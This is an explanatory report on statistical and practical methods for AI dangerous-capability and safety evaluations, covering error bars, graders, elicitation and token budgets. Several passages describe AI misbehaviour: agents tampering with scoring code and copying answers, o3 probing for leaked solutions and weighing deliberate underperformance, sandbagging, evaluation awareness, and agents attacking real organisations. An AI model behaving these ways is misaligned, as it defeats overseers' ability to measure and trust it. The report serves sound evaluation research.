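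Refusals also depend on wording, as the Morse code and past-tense workarounds showed. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistent results are across rewordings of the same request, and how much better attacks work when they come from a family left out of the main test.

A developer may also argue that a new model adds little danger because it is no more capable than its predecessor. Miller recommends testing such claims by comparing the two models task by task instead of comparing their totals. Suppose the new model solved 20 of the 100 hacking tasks and its predecessor solved 12. The difference is 8 points, and an interval calculated from the totals runs from −2 to 18, so the models might be equally good. Now suppose that both models solved the same 10 tasks, the new model alone solved another 10, and the old model alone solved 2. The interval calculated from the 100 individual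 differences runs from 1.4 to 14.6, which shows that the new model is better. This interval is narrower because mostly the same tasks are hard for both models, and the shared difficulty cancels out. By an exact calculation, if the models were equally able, the 12 tasks that only one model solved would split at least this unevenly only 4 per cent of the time.

Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a suite needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A suite of 198 questions, each answered once, has that chance only if the difference is at least about 13 points. A developer using a suite of that size could easily miss a 10-point rise in a dangerous ability.

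### Why small suites need different formulas

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. But suites that need expert-written tasks often have only tens or hundreds of items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time.

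The approximation is at its worst for a clean pass. If the model solves nothing, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a flat prior. Standard software calculates both in a line or two. For a suite of 20 tasks, the normal approximation and the Wilson formula give these 95 per cent intervals:

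| Tasks solved out of 20 | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 2 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |

If the threshold were 20 per cent, a model that solved one task would pass under the normal approximation but get an inconclusive result under the Wilson formula. If a model solved no tasks, the one-sided formula would give an upper bound of 14 per cent. The Wilson figure is higher mainly because its two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions.

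Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the collected results, does not solve the problem. If all twenty results are failures, every resample will be all failures too. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small suites, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against them for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

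Bowyer and colleagues accept that Miller's formulas work for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. The more common problem is missing error bars. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 published benchmark papers, only 16 per cent of which reported any statistics. Someone judging a pass will often have to calculate the error bars from the raw numbers, if the developer has published them.

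### Hierarchical models

A test suite usually has more structure than a list of tasks. For example, a hacking suite may cover several areas with a few tasks in each, and the model may attempt every task ten times. Averaging all the attempts together ignores that structure, while scoring each area separately leaves very few results per area. Hierarchical models are a compromise between the two. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes the version that AISI developed and released as software.

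HiBayES expresses the log-odds that the model succeeds on a given attempt as a sum, which can include the model's overall ability, an adjustment for the area, and further adjustments for the task or for how much reasoning the model was allowed. It treats the area adjustments as coming from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's spread from the results. This method, called partial pooling, gives an area with few attempts an estimate close to the overall average if the areas turn out to be similar, but keeps each area's estimate near its own score if they differ widely.

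The tester must also choose a prior for each quantity, and should simulate some results from the priors alone to check that the results are plausible. The software then draws thousands of sets of values compatible with both the priors and the data. It runs four separate chains of draws, and the tester checks that the chains agree before using the output. The interval is the narrowest range that contains 95 per cent of the draws. If the tester is unsure about the structure, such as whether to include an adjustment for difficulty, the software can compare how well each version is likely to predict new results.

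In one demonstration, HiBayES estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 47 per cent of the time on 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent of the time on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78 per cent because most of them tested reasoning. HiBayES placed overall performance midway between the two areas. Plain averaging could also produce a false pass if the model couldn't do most of the tasks in a suite but could do a small part of them.

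Luettgau and colleagues also criticise fixed thresholds, because a difference as small as 24.9 versus 25.1 per cent does not separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that a model's true success rate is above a given level. For the model that solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks, a simple version with a flat prior gives a probability of about 14 per cent that the true rate is above 25 per cent. Whoever decides on the release can then consider whether that probability is acceptable.

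If a model is dangerous in one narrow area and the suite has only a few tasks there, partial pooling pulls the estimate for that area down towards the harmless average, so the tester should also publish the raw counts for each area. The paper's rule that two models are equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's is also risky, because a very small test produces a wide interval, which may contain the other model's interval for that reason alone. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to require that the interval for the difference between the models exclude anything larger.

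Hierarchical models seem to have an advantage on tests of agents, where data are scarcest. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, compared them with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

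*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind). Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of test questions. A claim that a model lacks an ability is a claim about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider interval.

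The NIST report applies mixed models, which are closely related to HiBayES, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also distinguish between two patterns that can produce the same average. The language models scored about 83 per cent on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. They tended to get each table question either consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the fallacy questions were more likely to vary from run to run. If the tasks were dangerous, a low score with this kind of variation would be more worrying than one without it, because someone who kept trying would eventually get what they wanted.

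### Checking the graders

Experts or other language models must judge whether an open-ended answer is dangerous. To show that these judgments are reliable, testers usually report how well two graders agree. The most familiar statistic, Cohen's kappa, is the rate at which the graders agree minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. It is suitable when the same two graders sort every answer into unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing grades and ordered scales.

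*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The paper proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model can be released. It also criticises the common practice of calling any value above 0.61 "substantial" agreement, a label that comes from behavioural research with human raters.

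An automated grader can agree closely with experts and still make the errors that matter most for a pass, which are missed harmful answers. If experts judge 20 of 1,000 answers harmful, and the grader flags 14 of those 20 and nothing else, the two agree on 99.4 per cent of answers. Kappa and alpha are both 0.82, which meets Caban's strictest standard, yet the grader has missed 30 per cent of the harmful answers. The tester should report this miss rate separately and use it to correct the results. After 520 trials in which such a grader flags nothing, the correction raises the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers from 0.57 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

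Arawjo shows that agreement statistics can also mislead in comparisons between models. Ordinary significance tests on an AI judge's scores produced too many false findings. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement between the judge and humans was "almost perfect". AI judges have systematic biases, for example towards longer or more confident answers. If one model tends to write such answers, the bias looks like a real difference between the models.

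Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which experts mark a random sample of the answers and their marks are used to correct the judge's average. If the judge flags 3 per cent of all answers, but flags 2.5 per cent of the sample where the experts flag 4 per cent, the 1.5-point difference is added to the judge's 3 per cent to give a corrected estimate of 4.5 per cent. The method works well for ordinary quality scores, but for rare harms it needs a large sample or one that deliberately includes suspicious answers. If 2 per cent of answers are harmful, a random sample of 25 will contain no harmful answers 60 per cent of the time, so the experts will have no missed harm to correct for.

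The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) introduces a statistical framework that assesses an automated grader and answers the main question of the study using it in the same analysis. If a tester validates the grader first and then treats its grades as correct, the final uncertainty interval leaves out the grader's errors.

### Whether the tasks represent the danger

Graders can agree perfectly about the results of a badly designed task. Caban describes an earlier study of ten popular benchmarks for agents, which found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the time. This check is easy to repeat on other capability tests, where any score above zero for an agent that does nothing means the scoring is wrong.

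Simulated users cause subtler errors. Caban reports an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people in four countries, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones. In a test of a dangerous ability, underestimating a model's performance on hard tasks could lead to a false pass, since those tasks are most likely to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

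A suite may also leave out the danger entirely. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks by the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6 per cent tested a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent tested the reliability of its performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without help. Developers and institutes have private tests for some of these abilities, but good results on public benchmarks don't show whether a model has them.

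Caban argues that such flaws multiply. If the tasks preserve 70 per cent of what a test should measure, the simulation 80 per cent and the grading 75 per cent, only 42 per cent is left. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a proved result, and could not quantify the grading for the benchmarks examined. The 42 per cent figure is best read as a warning against checking only one stage.

Even well-made test prompts may differ from what people type into the finished product. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, one based on word frequencies and the other on a neural network's representation of each sentence, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (about 0.18 against 0.06).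 By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

This comparison shows that the benchmarks do not resemble everyday conversation, which is unsurprising because their designers wanted to imitate attackers. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, but that no large public collection of real attacks exists to test this. The similarity scores also measure topic and wording, not whether a model responds to two prompts in the same way. A model might refuse a harmful request just as firmly whether it is worded like a benchmark prompt or like everyday conversation.

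A clean run bounds the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. If a model fails on every encoded request but the test contains none, the true failure rate depends entirely on how many people send encoded requests. More trials or a better interval will not reveal this. The usual statistical methods do not address it either. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that Miller's framework and HiBayES both assume that the test data represent how people will use the system, but neither explicitly models that use. A developer who applies a pass to real use should explain why the test prompts are a fair sample, or at least list the kinds of request they leave out.

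### Reading the logs

Agent tests have the least written guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard tests, agent tests and the interpretation of results. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agent tests raise further questions about the scaffold (the software around the model) and the sealed environment in which the agent runs.

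Most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent reached the goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers must also read the logs, meaning everything the agent received, did and produced, along with the grader's decision. The group includes researchers from AISI, which has published its own case for reading transcripts of agent tests. They read hundreds of logs and compared what they found with reports from several testing organisations. The flaws they collected distort capability scores in both directions:

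| Flaw | Examples from the logs | Likely error in a test of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or missing tools | Tool errors account for half or more of failed tasks in some tests | False pass |
| Faulty scoring | A scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable on a set of software tasks | False pass |
| Refusals counted as failures | The model declines the task or stops without explanation | False pass |
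| Looking up the answer | Agents find the solutions to hacking exercises on blogs | False alarm |
| Shortcuts | Agents copy a future version of the code or return a fixed answer | False alarm |
| Tampering with the test | Agents change the scoring code so that it reports success | False alarm about the ability, but real evidence of cheating |

In a capability evaluation, the tester should count refusals separately from failures and repeat those tasks with a helpful-only version of the model. Excluding invalid runs can change a result considerably. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 independent runs, which puts an upper bound of 3 per cent on its success rate. The tester then finds in the logs that a tool crashed in 40 of the runs and that the model refused in another 20. Only the remaining 40 runs tested the ability, and they give an upper bound of 7.2 per cent. A model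 that was on its way to succeeding may also run out of its token budget, the limit on how much text it can read and write.

Kirgis and colleagues showed how large such errors can be on the airline section of τ-Bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. By this measure, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had made the best agents look only about half as capable as they were.

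Cheating makes a capability score too high, but discarding the runs in which it occurred can make the score too low. An agent that found the answer on a blog may also have been able to work it out, so marking its run as a failure may produce a false pass. It is better to remove the shortcut and run the task again. Scores can also be too high without any cheating. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a bug-fixing test.

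In a propensity test, an agent that crashes at the start does nothing wrong, so a broken test gives a perfect safety record. Before accepting a pass, the tester needs to confirm from the logs that the agent was working normally and had a real opportunity to misbehave. The logs can also show misbehavior that the agent attempted or considered but that its final answers don't reveal. Kirgis and colleagues describe two such cases with OpenAI's o3. In one, it searched a file's metadata for a leaked solution and did not find one. In the other, it considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly.

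Testers often use language models to search logs, because a single run can contain thousands of steps. These searches need the same checks as any other automated grader. Kirgis and colleagues advise testers to decide first what they are looking for. When the target is a rare and serious act, such as deleting a database, they recommend a search that misses as little as possible, since a person can easily check the few cases it flags. A search that finds nothing counts as a pass, and the tester can measure how often it misses cases by planting known examples in the logs and counting how many it finds.

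## Eliciting the model's full ability before recording a failure

A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the test's settings may have kept it from succeeding. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model.

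Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The tester decides whether safeguards are on, which prompts and tools the model gets, how many attempts and tokens it may use, and whether to train it further on similar tasks. If a model deliberately underperforms, testers need other tests as well.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Testing the helpful-only version of a model shows what it can do, but only testing the version that customers get can show whether its safeguards work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish both results.

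They illustrate this with four old models. They estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that models almost never refuse them. They then rewrote some of these as 39 openly dangerous requests and counted how many each model answered.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
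| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is measured, but o1 refused far more often. Its refusal rate alone would make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it would give much better-informed help to anyone who got round its safeguards. If 60 per cent accuracy were too high, OpenAI would need stronger safeguards on GPT-4o, while for o1 the priority would be to stop people from stealing the model or retraining it to comply. The numbers are rough because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards. They also used only 39 requests, so a model that answered five of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 27 per cent.

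Even if tests find that a model can't help with a weapon, it is still useful to test whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues argue that the refusals will matter for the next, more capable model. A more immediate reason is that the pass on ability may be false, in which case working safeguards would still give some protection. Anthropic had both kinds of evidence for Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, and the finished model refused to try.

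A model version described as having no safeguards may still refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues found refusals in hacking tests that Meta had described as running "without guardrails". Testers should therefore count refusals in the helpful-only version too. NAAIMES also advises them to document any attempts to bypass the safeguards and the results.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist the institute introduced in 2025. The tester first sets a baseline, decides how to analyse the results and runs a small pilot. To improve performance, the tester can then prompt the model to plan or to divide the task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The tester also looks for and fixes gross failures,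 such as misuse of a tool. AISI's researchers also record the changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute admits that parts of this work are still a craft.

Someone who tries many prompts may find one that happens to suit the tasks. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. When tasks are scarce, this leaves few for the final test. Of 100 tasks, perhaps 25 would remain, and if the model failed all 25, the upper bound on its success rate would be 11 per cent, assuming the tasks are independent. But the split mainly protects against overstating the model's ability. If the model also fails all the tuning tasks under the final settings, the tester can reasonably count those failures too, since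 tuning on them could only have helped.

Evidence on how much the scaffold matters is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of a set of software tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. The choice of scaffold would have decided whether the model reached a 50 per cent threshold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffold for nine models, and a gap of 39 points for a tenth model.

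Other studies found smaller effects of the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) repeated identical runs to separate the scaffold's effect from chance. On a set of 447 tasks, eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds were within 5 points, and a difference measured on one model did not carry over to another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the choice of model affects scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold.

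No ranking of scaffolds holds for every model, so a tester should try several on each new model. The developer's own scaffold is not always the best. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold, and OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, never gave a GPT model its highest score. Computing resources also affect scores. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least resources.

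### How attempts and tokens change the score

The most detailed evidence on attempts and tokens comes from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It reports results for up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five public benchmarks. For the other two, both hacking tests, the paper reuses AISI's earlier results from ten models on 71 short exercises and five models on The Last Ones. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

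All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When its working text grew too long, a model summarized it and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each model made five runs at each task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five with confirmation only that the answer had been saved. The hacking tests had five runs per task, all with feedback.

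| Public benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain over usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
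| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains behind the two largest averages varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from a token budget at the top of the usual range. AISI's shorter account of the research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. Readers need to know the starting budget to interpret any such gain.

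McFadyen and colleagues considered a model to have levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. On TerminalBench and the short hacking exercises, every model was still improving at the largest budget. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

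A model's score can level off before the model reaches its limit. On HealthBench, more tokens in a single run barely helped, but splitting the same budget across ten runs raised the share of questions that the model answered well at least once from 50 to 78 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, broken tasks may partly explain the levelling off. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and the models were already solving about two thirds.

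Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five public benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right and 9 when it was not. A tester should provide this feedback if a real attacker would have it. A hacker can see at once whether a stolen password works, but someone who wants to make a pathogen can't easily tell which of a dozen suggested methods is correct. A score that credits any correct answer therefore overstates how much the model would help that person. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

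Newer models gained more from large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks (which the study calls reach) and solved them in more of their runs (reliability). Reach grew with each generation on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and reliability grew on all but HealthBench. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task, but on only four of the six. A developer who keeps using the same small budget may therefore miss more of the real ability with each new model.

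AISI had already seen this in hacking tests with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) explains that older models soon lost track of long tasks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Models from November 2025 onwards made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

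### Choosing a token budget

If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the result is a minimum estimate of its ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If the example followed that pattern, the model would gain about 5.4 points per doubling and cross a 25 per cent threshold at about 26 million tokens. A pass at 2 million tokens would therefore not hold for anyone able to use 13 times as many.

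Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work, although individual tasks vary a great deal. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking tasks that the best models can do reliably rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. A test of day-long tasks with a limit of 1 million tokens will produce failures whatever the model's ability.

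METR (2026) notes that a single score is enough if the curve levels off at a fairly low budget. If it doesn't, the tester can report the whole curve, or the cost at which the model first reaches the threshold. A reader can compare that cost with what a given attacker could spend.

Attackers differ in money, skill and access to computers, so the tester has to decide which attackers a pass is meant to cover. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a developer promises to test with the tools that "a particular threat actor might seek to leverage". The tester can estimate an attacker's computing budget in runs. AISI's hacking runs, with up to 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average, so a criminal group with $10,000 could afford around 1,000. If the model succeeds once in 200 runs, the group will almost certainly succeed at least once, but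 a tester who makes five runs has a 97 per cent chance of seeing no success. Ruling out a success rate that low would take about 600 runs without a success, or $6,000 for one task.

The group's 1,000 runs are less useful if a failed attack alerts the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes settings where earlier attempts have lasting effects from those where the attacker can start afresh.

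Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. Cost per success is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, where the model spends tokens on hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who wants many successes. But it is a poor stopping point for a tester who wants to certify a pass, because the success rate may still be rising there and an attacker may need only one success. If the model never succeeds, the measure can't be calculated.

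Large budgets can also overstate some risks. A model that can design an attack only with millions of dollars' worth of tokens poses no present danger in an amateur's hands, so a score at that budget would overstate the risk from amateurs. Extra tokens also sometimes add little. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On one easy mathematics benchmark, the second half of an agent's budget, about 11 million tokens, added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra tokens refined the agent's first strategy but did not lead it to a better one. In one international exercise, a larger budget barely helped one of the models. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank in the later stages.

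Compute is the other constraint. The evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* takes five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. The paper also found that 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens can distinguish one generation of models from the next. But before passing a model, a tester needs to know which new tasks it will be able to solve at a high budget, and the smaller runs are bad at predicting that.

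### Further training on similar tasks

Prompts may not bring out an ability that training would reveal. METR (2024) recommended that testers at least train a model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, although it called its recommendations informed guesses. Whether testers should train the model further depends on what an attacker could do. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. If the weights are private, an outsider has to steal them or use a training service that the developer offers to customers.

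Improving an agent can take little computing power. Wei and colleagues found that an attacker with eight hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, could raise an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting level, without outside help. A tester who uses the whole computing budget on repeated attempts by an unimproved agent may underestimate what the agent could achieve if some of that budget went to improving it.

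*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when training raises a model's score, it may have made an existing behaviour more reliable or created a new one, and that the score alone doesn't show which. The distinction makes no difference to the risk if attackers could do the same training. It does matter if nobody outside the company can retrain the model, because clever prompting might also bring out an existing ability, while an ability created by the training would not be in the released model. If training doesn't raise the score, the model may still have the ability, because the tester may have used too few examples or taught the model a method that doesn't suit it.

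### When new tools overtake a pass

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. AISI's 2025 protocol cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that several models scored significantly higher on this set of software tasks when retested. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), new tools raised a model's score on the same tasks from 52.2 to 54.2 per cent with no further training, and training the model with the tools raised it by more. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory added 5.6 points and better tools 3.3, while a new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3.

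These gains are from software engineering tasks and may be larger or smaller for dangerous ones. They may also shrink as developers train models to work as agents from the start. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that weaker models benefited from an elaborate hand-built search procedure, while stronger ones did as well or better in one plain session. For the newest models, falling token prices may therefore do more than new scaffolds to make an old pass outdated, because more people will be able to afford larger token budgets.

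Developers' rules don't fully reflect this. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) observes that leading developers already test with strong scaffolds, but mostly reassess a model after new training, not when somebody builds a better scaffold for it. The AI Security Institute recommended in 2024 that testing continue after release as new tools and techniques appear. A developer can also leave a margin for later tools. If they might add 10 points and the threshold is 25 per cent, a pass should require an upper bound below 15 per cent.

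### What to ask about "0 of 20 hard tasks"

Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 0 of 20 hard hacking tasks in one run at each. If the tasks are independent, the upper bound on its success rate is 14 per cent. A reader should first check that the tasks can be solved before relying on that figure. Epoch AI examined 40 software tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and found that 14 were invalid. At the same rate, 7 of the 20 hacking tasks would be impossible, and the bound for the other 13 would be 21 per cent. The best reassurance is a list showing that a human expert or another model has solved each task.

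The reader should then check whether testers used a helpful-only version of the model, whether they counted its refusals, and which tools and scaffolds they tried. Running each task only once also gives little evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its runs has more than a one-in-three chance of solving none of 20 tasks if each is run once.

When a model has no successes, its success curve is zero at every token budget, so it looks level even if the model was close to a solution. The number of runs that ran out of tokens is better evidence, as is partial progress, such as how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones the model completed. Readers can also compare the budget with the time the tasks would take a person, but only if the report gives the token limit, and 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked did not.

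A more useful report might state that in November 2026 the helpful-only model, using the best of four scaffolds, solved none of 13 tasks that experts had solved in under eight hours. It would add that the model had ten runs at each task, with 50 million tokens per run, and that it refused in none of the runs and ran out of tokens in three. At AISI's average cost, this would be a pass against attackers who use that month's tools and spend about $100 on a task.

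## Testing whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, sandbagging and ordinary differences between tests and use can each make test results misleading, but they affect different kinds of pass. If a model deliberately holds back an ability, a generous token budget will not reveal it. If a model behaves well only in tests, its good behaviour there is little evidence of how it will behave in use.

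Evaluation awareness mainly undermines passes on propensity evaluations, because a model that recognises a test of its honesty can be honest only during the test. Awareness can also cause false alarms. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. After agents in one of AISI's hacking tests attacked real organisations in July 2026, AISI could not tell how far the model had recognised that its targets were real, according to a passage of the incident report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

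Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can make a pass on a capability evaluation unreliable. To sandbag only in tests, a model needs some way to recognise them, but a model that recognises every test may still do its best. Sandbagging also doesn't have to be the model's own plan. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could accidentally cause sandbagging, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do it.

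A model can behave differently in use than in tests because the situations differ, even if it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Such differences mostly affect propensity and safeguard evaluations, where a pass holds only for situations like those in the test. In capability evaluations, the corresponding problem is ordinary under-elicitation.

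### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest method is to show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this with nine leading models in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best model reached 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. The best score on agent transcripts was 0.95.

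Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. The transcripts differed from those used in 2025, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

The result depends heavily on which questions testers ask. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said the purpose was to measure its performance, but it usually said the same transcripts came from a test. Li and colleagues therefore chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

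A tester who compares a new model's test transcripts with real conversations from another company's model may partly be measuring a difference in style. In one experiment, every model that judged conversations rated those written by Claude as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the conversations accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

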